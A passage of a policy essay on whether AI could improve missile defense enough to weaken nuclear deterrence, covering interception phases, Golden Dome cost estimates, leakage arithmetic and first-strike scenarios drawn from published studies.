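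An interceptor's range helps determine whether it can protect cities as well as missiles. A long-range Spartan near a missile field could also protect distant cities, while a short-range Sprint could defend only the area around it. Covering some 200 large American urban areas would have taken an impractical number of Sprints. But a country that could mass-produce short-range interceptors cheaply might start by defending its silos and later add its cities. Air defenses raise a similar concern. In the 1960s, some American intelligence analysts thought a Soviet air defense system near Tallinn could stop ballistic missiles, so the ABM Treaty banned giving air defense missiles that ability or testing them against ballistic missiles.

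Protected leaders can order retaliation, but they can also order a first strike and expect to survive the response. If they care more about their own lives than about their citizens, defending them weakens deterrence even when every other city is exposed. Leaving them undefended is also dangerous, because a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war may launch early or let junior officers launch without orders. Which danger is greater depends on the leaders, and the test cannot determine it.

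### Applying the test to AI tools

Under the treaty, each side used its own satellites and other sensors to check the other's compliance. These could show where a radar stood and which way it faced, but not what its software did. An engineer can also copy software from one system to another without any visible construction.

AI could help defend missile silos by predicting which silo each warhead will hit, so that the defenders can ignore warheads that will miss and concentrate on saving selected missiles. The interceptors would work inside the atmosphere, where warheads are easier to identify because air resistance has already stripped away light decoys. A rival could photograph the launchers, estimate the interceptors' range from their size and tests, and measure the distance to the nearest city. It could not check whether the same tracking software also guided long-range interceptors elsewhere.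 But short-range interceptors beside remote silos cannot protect a distant city however good their software is, so limits on range and location would be more useful than limits on the AI.

Software could plan a missile submarine's route, quiet its machinery or notice that another vessel is following it. None of this would stop a warhead from reaching a city, so the tool easily passes the test of protecting missiles rather than people. But a model of what makes submarines detectable could also help a navy find a rival's. Outsiders could verify almost nothing about such a tool, because revealing how submarines hide would help an attacker find them. They could look in their own submarines' patrol areas for the equipment a hunt would need, such as networks of undersea sensors or large numbers of drones. Even that evidence might be ambiguous, since a navy also uses sensors to protect its own submarines.

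Wheeler told the 1969 meeting that American warning radars had produced false signals. A tool that recognized them would make a mistaken launch less likely, and faster detection would give bombers more time to take off. A rival can see where a ground radar is and which way it faces. But a rule that sensors must face outward makes no sense for the low-orbit satellites the United States is developing to follow missiles through much of their flight, because they circle the Earth. Deaile expects continuous coverage to take dozens of these satellites, and perhaps hundreds. Their tracking data could warn a president or guide an interceptor. A rival could count the satellites and watch for tests with interceptors, but seeing no tests would not prove that the satellites couldn't guide interceptors.

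Lawrence Korb and Stephen Cimbala describe the American command system as a web of networks connecting the president to military commanders (*The Future of Missile Defense*, The National Interest, 2024). AI could reroute orders around destroyed links, and other tools could protect the network from hacking. The same network could carry the order for a first strike, but a country striking first can choose a moment when all its links are working. A country that has just been hit needs the backup routes more, so these tools mostly support retaliation. Outsiders could see antennas, bunkers and command aircraft, but the owner could not demonstrate how the software works without also revealing where to attack.

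AI that helps interceptors protect a whole country fails the test because it reduces the damage that a rival's retaliation can do. Rivals could still count the interceptors, but they could infer less from the number about how many warheads the defense could engage. If better software let a defender fire two interceptors at each warhead instead of four, the same number of interceptors could engage twice as many warheads, with no change visible from space. This would weaken the reassurance that the United States offers Russia and China by keeping its interceptors few and publicly known.

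Some tools protect no particular place. Korb and Cimbala discuss "left of launch" techniques, such as cyberattacks that disable missiles before they take off. A government could accurately describe these as a defense of its silos, its cities or its command. But Korb and Cimbala argue that if only one side had them, it would in effect have a first-strike capability. Such a tool has the same effect on a rival's ability to retaliate whichever description is used, so asking what it protects doesn't help in judging it.

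## How much could AI improve missile defense?

A nationwide shield can threaten a rival's ability to retaliate only if it works. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades, and write that nobody has shown that any of the resulting systems could intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. AI could remove some of the obstacles. Better software might tell warheads from decoys more reliably and decide sooner when to fire, and AI engineers might make interceptors much cheaper. But software cannot make an enemy missile's engines burn longer or shorten the distance an interceptor has to travel.

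### The steps of an interception

A missile fired from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, the midcourse phase. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about a minute before it strikes.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system that now defends the whole continental United States against such missiles. It tries to hit warheads in space, and has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes how the system would engage a warhead.

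Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within about a minute. Radars in places such as Japan, Alaska and Greenland then follow the missile, and computers predict its path. AI could combine readings from many sensors to track the missile more accurately, but only if the sensors can detect it. A one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometers up would create a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 kilometers wide, and the system's main tracking radars could not follow anything behind it. Radars that use shorter wavelengths might still detect objects through the cloud part of the time.

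The next step, discrimination, means telling the warhead from decoys and debris, and it has troubled engineers most. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. It can also make every balloon look slightly different so that the warhead doesn't stand out. Pieces of the spent rocket add more false targets.

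AI should be better than older programs at spotting small differences in how these objects wobble, cool or reflect radar. But it has to learn what the differences look like, and hardly any real examples exist. The United States has run only 20 interception tests since 1999, at $200 million to $300 million each. As of 2021, none had included complex countermeasures. When testers did use decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor with the difference beforehand. Developers could train an AI on simulated decoys, but they would have to guess what Russia, China or North Korea had built. An attacker can test warhead-concealing balloons indoors, where satellites can't see them, so the AI might not encounter the attacker's real countermeasures until a war.

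A new kind of sensor might help more than better analysis. A laser pulse would vaporize a little of an object's surface, and the recoil would push a balloon slightly off course but barely move a warhead. This would in effect weigh each object, and a light decoy cannot easily fake its weight. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could become able to disarm its rivals, and considers weighing objects this way the best use of lasers in missile defense. Someone would still have to build the laser and get it within range. The Pentagon once planned to put lasers for tracking and discrimination on drones, but it requested no money for them in its 2022 budget.

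Once the system has chosen its targets, it assigns interceptors to them. Operators would currently fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. They could save interceptors by firing, checking whether they destroyed the target, and firing again only if they missed. Engineers call this "shoot-look-shoot." AI could manage it much faster than people, but the method requires sensors that can confirm a hit on a real warhead, and the United States has never tested its system this way.

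Finally, the interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a 1.4-meter device that destroys the warhead by steering into it. The kill vehicle's sensors detect the objects ahead as points of light about one minute before the collision, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Faster software would help, but the thrusters can move the kill vehicle only a limited distance sideways in that time. Engineers have become good at this step. The physicist David Wright says in Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* that under good conditions an interceptor can "hit a bullet with a bullet" a fairly high percentage of the time. This accuracy is of little use, however, if the kill vehicle is steering toward a decoy balloon instead of the warhead.

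### What 44 interceptors can do

The American system hit its target in 11 of its 20 tests, or 55 percent. If operators fire four interceptors at a target and each has an independent 55 percent chance of hitting it, all four will miss about 4 percent of the time (0.45⁴ ≈ 0.041), so the chance of stopping each target is about 96 percent. According to Pimpale, President Trump's 2017 figure of 97 percent came from similar arithmetic.

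With 44 interceptors, the system can engage 11 targets in this way. The chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959 to the eleventh power, or about 63 percent.

The real figure is probably worse, because failures may not be independent. Four interceptors with the same design flaw can all miss for the same reason. If the sensors have mistaken a balloon for the warhead, all four will go after the balloon. Suppose the system picks the wrong object for one warhead in ten. The chance of stopping each warhead then falls from 96 to 86 percent, and the chance of stopping all 11 falls from 63 to 20 percent. Firing more interceptors at the chosen objects would help little, because even an unlimited supply would raise the chance of stopping all 11 to only 31 percent.

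The 55 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from a few scripted tests of several kill vehicle designs, and only two of the tests used targets that imitated warheads from intercontinental missiles. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, concluding that the complete system has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

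AI could let the same 44 interceptors engage more targets. If better guidance raised each one's success rate from 55 to 80 percent, two would stop a target as reliably as four do now, and the system could engage 22 targets. Shoot-look-shoot, in which operators fire two interceptors and then two more only if both miss, would help even at 55 percent. It would use an average of 2.4 interceptors per target, so 44 would be enough for about 18 targets. But an attacker can easily cancel gains of this size. At four interceptors per object, a single missile that released one warhead and ten convincing balloons would use up all 44.

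Lamb and Grego list several limited attacks that a small defense might face. A missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads. A limited strike by Russia or China might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and one Russian submarine acting without authority could launch about 100 warheads on 16 missiles. At four interceptors per warhead, today's system could engage the accidental launch but neither of the others, even without decoys. The American Physical Society study, which Lamb chaired and Grego co-chaired, predicts that American capabilities will remain low for 15 years.

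### Hitting missiles earlier or later

Hitting a missile in its boost phase avoids the balloons, because the missile hasn't released them yet. But the missile is hard to reach in time, because an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air usually has to start within about 500 kilometers of the collision point.

The study modeled an attack on Boston by North Korea's Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile whose engines burn for about 170 seconds. The defender would need about 30 seconds to detect the launch and 15 more to work out where the missile was going. It would have to hit the missile within 145 seconds of launch. For launches from the north of the country, the study found no safe position from which even a fast interceptor could reach the missile in time. Software that calculated the missile's course instantly would save only 15 seconds. Russia and China can launch from much deeper inside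 their territory, where only interceptors in orbit could reach the missiles in time.

Each orbiting interceptor is within range of a given launch site only briefly, so a defender needs a great many. The study estimated how many it would take to stop North Korean missiles launched at almost the same time.

| Missiles launched | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
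|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers assume that interceptors never fail, and they leave Alaska and some northern cities unprotected.

AI could greatly shorten the decision time. A sufficiently reliable AI might distinguish an attack from a space launch almost immediately and fire without waiting for a person. Against ten solid-fuel missiles, eliminating the 30-second decision time would reduce the number of interceptors needed by 20,000. Another 16,000 would still be needed, because the missiles' engines would still stop after 170 seconds. According to the study, machine learning might gain some time, but nobody has measured how much. If the AI fired by mistake, it could destroy a harmless rocket over China or Russia.

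The attacker has countermeasures here too. It can launch decoy rockets, make its missiles swerve, or shoot down interceptors in orbit. A successful hit may also leave the warhead intact, so it falls short and explodes in another country, such as Canada.

In the terminal phase, air resistance strips away light decoys only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. AI could choose the right target in a fraction of a second, but the interceptor would still need time to reach it, so a national defense would need batteries around every city, as with the Sprint interceptors of the 1960s.

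### What the United States plans to build

On January 27, 2025, Trump ordered a defense against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. That May he said the project, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has since described more modest priorities. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he set out two stages in a speech that September. The first, due by 2028, would link existing systems to defend against a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation." The second, due by 2035, would add new technologies, including better sensors and directed energy weapons such as lasers.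 The American Physical Society found wide agreement that lasers able to destroy long-range missiles during boost would not be feasible within the 15 years it considered.

Guetlein expects the program to cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes spending for Congress, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon had not published its design, so the CBO estimated the cost of a hypothetical system that would do what Trump's order asked. Guetlein complained that the CBO had not consulted his office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. The CBO's national security director says the Pentagon refused the agency's requests for briefings.

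About 70 percent of the purchase cost in the CBO's estimate would go to orbiting interceptors. The 7,800 satellites could engage up to ten long-range missiles launched at almost the same time. On the ground, three sites would each have 60 large interceptors, four others would each have 48 smaller ones, and 35 regional sites would provide shorter-range defense. The CBO concluded that Russia or China could still overwhelm this system, which would cost more than six times Guetlein's estimate (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

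The Space Force is using a prize contest to develop the orbiting interceptors. In August 2026, Guetlein announced that 12 companies had passed the first of four milestones, which involved ground tests of components such as engines and data links. To pass the second, a company must fly its system and show that it can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Flight tests start in 2027. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. The Space Force expects to award $3.2 billion in prizes altogether, with larger production contracts to follow if the interceptors look feasible.

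Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control. AI could be very useful there because a layered defense has only seconds to decide which interceptors to fire at which objects. But a faster command system would still run out of interceptors if it could not recognize the decoys.

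### Could AI make interceptors cheap?

Supporters of missile defense blame politics for much of its poor record. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that administrations and Congresses of both parties kept changing their priorities and funding, which left the United States with a small and technologically limited system. A large fall in costs would make a missile defense program easier to sustain.

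Pimpale imagines a mid-2030s in which AI does most programming and much of the work of engineers, and predicts that the price of a ground-based interceptor will drop from about $70 million to $3 million. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could probably build today's interceptor for a quarter of its price even without AI. Rocket Lab's Electron, a small commercial rocket, costs the company about $5.7 million per launch, including salaries and research that AI could largely replace. Pimpale therefore expects the rocket part of an interceptor to cost $1 million to $2 million, and the kill vehicle and other costs to bring the total to $3 million.

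The Pentagon, however, expects to spend $18 billion on 31 Next Generation Interceptors, or about $580 million each. This average includes development, so it overstates what one more interceptor would cost, but it also shows how expensive it is to get one to work at all. The United States made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the existing kill vehicle. AI could speed up such work considerably, since much of it is design and software. It would help less with the silos, which cost about $21 million each, mostly for materials and manual labor. At Pimpale's interceptor price, a silo would cost seven times as much as the interceptor inside it, so Pimpale suggests storing interceptors in groups.

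Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $20 billion. Half would pay for launches, at $100 per kilogram for interceptors weighing 1,000 kilograms each. The other half would buy the interceptors for $100,000 apiece. Both prices are forecasts. Pimpale puts the current launch price at about $1,600 per kilogram, and the price of similar interceptors planned in the 1980s at $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. At those prices, the 100,000 interceptors would cost $250 billion to $310 billion.

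The CBO estimate implies that each satellite would cost about $90 million, compared with Pimpale's $200,000 including launch. Part of the difference is probably the cost of replacements, because satellites in low orbits wear out or fall back to Earth. Cheaper launches explain only some of the rest. Defense News (2025) cites older estimates of $264 billion to $831 billion for 1,300 to 2,000 orbiting interceptors. Launches made up less than half of those costs, so the savings Pimpale predicts depend heavily on cheaper interceptors.

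SpaceX planned to build and launch its Starlink satellites for about $3 million per metric ton, according to the American Physical Society. At that price, 100,000 of Pimpale's interceptors would cost $300 billion. To reach $20 billion, AI would have to cut their cost per ton to one-fifteenth that of some of the world's cheapest mass-produced satellites, even though an interceptor also needs powerful engines and precise sensors. According to the society's study, no Pentagon program has yet achieved commercial savings across a whole space system, and cheap hardware may be too unreliable for missile defense.

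Pimpale acknowledges that manufacturing is the main technical uncertainty. An AI might design an interceptor quickly, but making hundreds of thousands depends partly on know-how that comes from running factories. Pimpale allows three to five years for construction. The American Physical Society expects that designing and building an orbiting defense against North Korea alone would take a decade or more, but its estimate does not consider AI doing most of the engineering.

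A long construction period gives rivals time to respond. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that every attempt to use AI against a nuclear deterrent will lead to moves and countermoves, and new balloons take less time to make than thousands of satellites. In the same interview, Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president would have similar reasons to doubt an AI's assurance that a shield would work, because nobody can rehearse a full nuclear attack.

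### Nitze's cost rule

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, proposed two tests for missile defenses. A defense had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and expanding it had to cost less than the extra weapons needed to defeat it. The second test addressed the cost problem that Glenn Kent's Pentagon study had found.

Current American technology does badly on both tests. The ground-based system depends on a few large radars with little backup, and anti-satellite weapons could destroy interceptors in orbit. The American Physical Society estimates that an attacker could add one missile to a salvo for about $20 million, and that a defender would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much on orbiting interceptors to match it. Four ground-based interceptors cost $280 million, or 14 times as much as the missile.

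If Pimpale is right about costs, ground-based interceptors could pass the cost test in the simplest case, a $20 million missile with a single warhead and no convincing decoys. Four interceptors would cost $12 million. But if the missile released five objects that might be warheads, firing four interceptors at each would cost $60 million.

Orbiting interceptors fail the test even at Pimpale's prices. Pimpale assumes that each additional missile fired from the same place requires another 10,000 interceptors, which would cost $2 billion. Even with the American Physical Society's lower figure of 1,600 interceptors for a solid-fuel missile, the defender would spend $320 million to stop a $20 million missile. The cost gap is smaller if the attacker fires more slowly. New interceptors move into range about every 200 seconds, and a submarine fires roughly one missile a minute, so each new group of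 interceptors would face only three or four missiles.

AI could also make the attacker's weapons cheaper. Missiles and interceptors both need engines, electronics and guidance, so if two rivals had equally good AI, the cost ratio might hardly change. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on one country having a large lead. Even then, Pimpale considers it implausible that a defense could stop an undamaged Russian or Chinese arsenal, and Lamb and Grego reach the same conclusion for the foreseeable future. Pimpale is much more hopeful about stopping the few dozen warheads that might survive a first strike.

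Getting better at telling warheads from decoys could matter more than making interceptors cheaper. Suppose a defender wanted to let through fewer than one warhead out of 1,000 on average, using interceptors that each hit 55 percent of the time. If it could perfectly distinguish warheads from decoys, it would need nine interceptors per warhead, or 9,000 in total. At $3 million each, they would cost $27 billion, which a superpower could afford. But if every warhead came with ten balloons that the defender couldn't tell from warheads, it would need 99,000 interceptors, at a cost of about $300 billion. The attacker could add more balloons for far less than the defender would pay to shoot at them.

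## Can an imperfect missile shield still undermine deterrence?

A defense that stops 99% of warheads would probably stop all of them in an attack of 20, but would let through about 10 in an attack of 1,000. A state that struck first would have to stop only the warheads that survived its strike, which is why the argument that AI could break nuclear deterrence depends largely on combining a first strike with a shield.

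### Leakage and the size of the attack

Suppose a defense faces N warheads and stops each one with probability p. On average, N(1 − p) get through. The chance that none gets through is p to the power N, which shrinks quickly as the attack grows.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | 20 warheads | 100 warheads | 1,000 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 2 get through on average; 12 percent chance of none | 10 on average; almost no chance of none | 100 on average; almost no chance of none |
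| 99 percent | 0.2 on average; 82 percent chance of none | 1 on average; 37 percent chance of none | 10 on average; almost no chance of none |
| 99.9 percent | 0.02 on average; 98 percent chance of none | 0.1 on average; 90 percent chance of none | 1 on average; 37 percent chance of none |

To have a 50 percent chance of stopping every warhead, the defense would have to stop each one with a probability of 96.6 percent in an attack of 20 warheads, 99.3 percent in an attack of 100 and 99.93 percent in an attack of 1,000.

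ACDIS, a security studies program at the University of Illinois, estimates that a single five-megaton explosion over New York would immediately kill 3.2 million people and injure 4.6 million (ACDIS, 2026). Most warheads are much less powerful, but any of them could devastate the center of a large city.

*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening 1999) used these formulas to calculate how effective the planned American defenses would have to be. The Pentagon wanted to be 95 percent confident of destroying 95 percent of a small attack. Wilkening calculated that a system meeting this standard would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping all of 20 warheads, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one would get through and could destroy a city.

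A second layer of interceptors lowers the hit rate each interceptor needs. 38 North's *Layered Defenses and Interceptor Efficiency* considers an attack by 50 warheads and a defender who wants a 75 percent chance of stopping them all. Each interceptor must hit its target 92 percent of the time with one layer, but only 73 percent of the time with two. These figures correspond to firing two interceptors at each warhead in each layer, so the second layer also doubles the number of interceptors.

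### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently. Real interceptors share designs, sensors and command systems, so one fault can affect many of them at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, one American interceptor reportedly failed a test because of a battery problem that apparently affected the whole fleet. Earlier tests under easier conditions had not revealed it.

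Combat can expose other shared weaknesses. In the 1991 Gulf War, poorly built Iraqi missiles swerved and broke apart in flight, and the fragments confused the American Patriot defenses, although Iraq had not been trying to build countermeasures. Wilkening reports that each Patriot interceptor apparently had a 9 to 25 percent chance of success, or possibly less, far below the original estimates.

Shared failures can also make an average misleading. One shield might stop each warhead independently with a probability of 99 percent, while another works perfectly 99 times in 100 but fails completely the other time. Against 1,000 warheads, both let through 10 on average. The first would almost certainly let some through, but rarely more than 20, while the second would have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all and a 1 percent chance of stopping none. A leader could not learn from a few dozen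 peacetime tests which kind of shield the country had.

### Adding a first strike

A first strike and a shield multiply each other's effect. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of 1,000 warheads would leave 50, and a shield that stopped 90 percent of those would let about five through.

Analysts disagree about whether cutting retaliation this far would matter. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic theorists see little value in destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy thinks the amount of damage a country would accept is a political question that can't be resolved with technology.

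*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper mainly about the race to build advanced AI, includes a formula that helps show what a shield changes. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds D(1 − π)/π.

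If a disarming strike has a 90 percent chance of success, victory must be worth at least one-ninth of the damage from failure to justify the attack. Better intelligence that raised the chance to 99 percent would lower this threshold to one ninety-ninth. A shield that cut the damage by 90 percent would lower it to one-ninetieth, even if the chance of success stayed at 90 percent. By this calculation, an imperfect shield could tempt a leader to strike almost as much as near-perfect knowledge of where the enemy's weapons are. In practice, damage would probably fall more slowly than the number of warheads, because a rival with few left could aim them at the largest cities.

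### Pimpale's scenario

Pimpale argues that a state with a large lead in AI could acquire all the parts of such a strategy at about the same time. It would have to meet three conditions:

1. It must prevent or delay "launch on warning," in which a rival fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warheads land.
2. It must find and destroy most of the rival's submarines and mobile launchers.
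3. Its missile defense must be able to stop whatever is left.

The third condition determines how well the attacker must do on the other two. Better tracking of submarines is of limited use if one missed submarine can destroy dozens of cities, but a good shield would make a few misses tolerable. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a shorter version of the argument, says that these capabilities have been out of reach because of their cost. AI that did most of the engineering could make it affordable to build surveillance satellites, underwater drones and interceptors together.

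Pimpale estimates that a state could break out of mutual vulnerability two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The two-year figure looks optimistic, since Pimpale also allows three to five years just to build the missile defense.

Pimpale thinks it highly likely that improved ground-based interceptors could defend against 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, which is also a demanding expectation. To have an even chance of stopping all 320 warheads, the shield would need a 99.8 percent chance of stopping each one. Firing four of today's interceptors at each warhead would give a 96 percent chance if their failures were independent, and about 13 warheads would still get through.

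Building the shield could also remove much of the advantage of surprise. Pimpale considers a strike in peacetime the most feasible, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of submarines at sea. But nobody could hide the construction of 100,000 orbiting interceptors, and a rival that had watched it for several years could keep more submarines on patrol and move its launchers out of their garrisons.

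Pimpale recognizes this problem and suggests that the leading state might build its forces openly instead. If its AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise new ones, the rival might eventually give in without a war. The shield would then serve mainly to coerce the rival.

Pimpale's account of AI is already out of date. Pimpale wrote that the AI systems of 2026 could complete one-hour tasks with 80 percent accuracy, expected AI to manage multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, and set the scenario between 2032 and 2038. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The design work could therefore begin years earlier than Pimpale assumed, but an earlier start would not necessarily mean a faster breakout, because building factories, launching satellites and testing hardware would still take time.

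### Could AI find all the weapons?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a disarming strike will remain extremely difficult. Their 80,000 Hours interview came out in March 2026, before some of the year's biggest advances in AI, but most of their objections concern the oceans, rivals' countermeasures and political judgment.

An attacker looking for submarines would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Most underwater drones cannot stay out for long, and a rival could sabotage sensors near its coast or create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Missing one submarine could be disastrous. If it carried 90 warheads, a shield with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one would have only a 40 percent chance of stopping them all.

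Researchers disagree about how much new technology will help find submarines. Pimpale expects satellites to reveal them at least briefly and underwater drones to follow them. The engineer David Stupples goes further, writing that the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines." In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found a real improvement only in AI that analyzes sound from underwater microphones, and he judged that improvement evolutionary. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

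Stefanick (2025) adds in *Undersea nuclear forces* that navies can use the same sensors and drones to protect their submarines. This should especially help Russia and China, whose submarines generally operate close to home. The evidence favors Sanchez and Stefanick on known technologies, but it is less reassuring about methods that a much more capable AI might discover.

AI may make mobile launchers easier to find. Intelligence agencies probably have more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. AI is well suited to sorting through them, which could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search or bomb. But the launchers' owner could respond without advanced AI by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster.

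One side has at times had an advantage. Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study suggesting that, under generous assumptions, the United States might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. But Winter-Levy maintains that the navy never tracked submarines well enough for a splendid first strike.

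### Would a leader take the risk?

An attacker could not safely test even parts of its plan. Testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to practice on models of the network. These would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. Plans to track submarines and missile-carrying trucks would also be hard to test, since a rival can hold back its best countermeasures until a war.

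Lalwani points out that even a president who believed an AI had found every weapon might hesitate to attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy thinks this was partly because American leaders did not want to start another war and believed the public would not tolerate an attack.

This is a strong argument against an unprovoked attack in peacetime, but a weaker one in a crisis. A leader who believes the enemy is about to attack has to compare the danger of striking first with the danger of waiting. A shield would make striking first look less dangerous, even if nobody was sure it would work.

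In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers AI systems that exceed human ability in every strategically important field. Delaney notes that even an early version of such a system might fail to neutralize a nuclear arsenal. States can keep their nuclear command networks physically separate from other networks, which would make them hard to hack. An attacker might send tiny drones to jam the launch mechanisms, but would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads could remain, and the victim would probably launch them.

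A good shield would weaken this argument. If 50 warheads remained and the shield had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the attacker would have a 61 percent chance of escaping unharmed. If the shield had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, about five would get through.

Delaney lists arguments on both sides without endorsing them all. One argument on the other side is that AI could speed up its own development and turn a small lead into a decisive one, perhaps with entirely new weapons. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance, roughly, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had such an AI. The estimate is about what Chinese leaders would believe, and they might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

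### Do countermeasures only buy time?

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts many of the doubts about a disarming strike, but argues that a nuclear arsenal only gives its owner time to develop better protection. It argues that a state without advanced AI of its own will not be able to use that time well.

The essay reaches different conclusions about two rivals of the United States, China and Russia. China would probably keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. As long as the United States was unsure that a first strike would work, China could keep improving its forces, which would create new uncertainty and give it more time. Russia has a much larger arsenal than China but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay suggests that the United States might not need to disarm Russia, whose economy could fall so far behind that the state eventually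 collapsed, as the Soviet Union did.

North Korea is a counterexample to the prediction about Russia. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. A poor state with a secure arsenal may be able to hold out for a long time.

The essay's argument about countermeasures depends largely on whether cheap ones keep working. A state that lags in AI can protect itself indefinitely if netting and dummy trucks fool even very advanced AI, but it will eventually run out of tricks if each new one works for only a few months. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could also make military deception more effective, so better AI could help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching.

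A desperate state also has options that no missile defense could stop. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that it could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a drastic cooling of the climate. It could also allow more people to order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless someone keeps canceling it. These measures might preserve the threat of retaliation, but they would make an accidental or unauthorized launch much more likely.

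### Which side adapts faster?

Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If states adapt more slowly, there will be "windows of vulnerability" in which a strike might succeed.

Some forms of adaptation are very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of America's new class of missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A state that ordered more submarines only after a rival had a working shield would probably be too late. Russia and China have already been adapting their forces to American missile defenses and long-range precision weapons, according to CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

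The attacker would face delays of its own. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to test a new technology and change their plans than AI takes to produce a breakthrough. A shield also gives rivals years of warning because they can see the launches and construction sites, whereas they get no warning of software that finds submarines in data a navy already collects.

The order of these advances therefore matters. A state could spend ten years openly building a modest shield without worrying any rival that had a large, well-hidden arsenal. If its AI then learned to find most of a rival's hidden weapons, the same shield could suddenly become a serious threat. Rivals would not know whether this had happened. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the mere impression that an adversary can locate a state's weapons may be enough to undermine deterrence. Rivals might therefore start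 preparing to launch sooner, long before they were actually vulnerable.

Countries with small arsenals would be in danger first. Suppose a first strike destroys 90 percent of a country's warheads, and the attacker's shield has a 95 percent chance of stopping each remaining one. A country that began with 1,000 warheads would have 100 left, and about five would get through. A country that began with 50 would have five left, and the attacker would have a 77 percent chance of stopping them all.

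A small nuclear state might be able to rely on its allies. Pimpale notes that attacking one NATO member could require neutralizing the American, British and French arsenals together. A state without such allies would depend on how many of its weapons an attacker couldn't find.

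## How have rivals responded to missile defenses?

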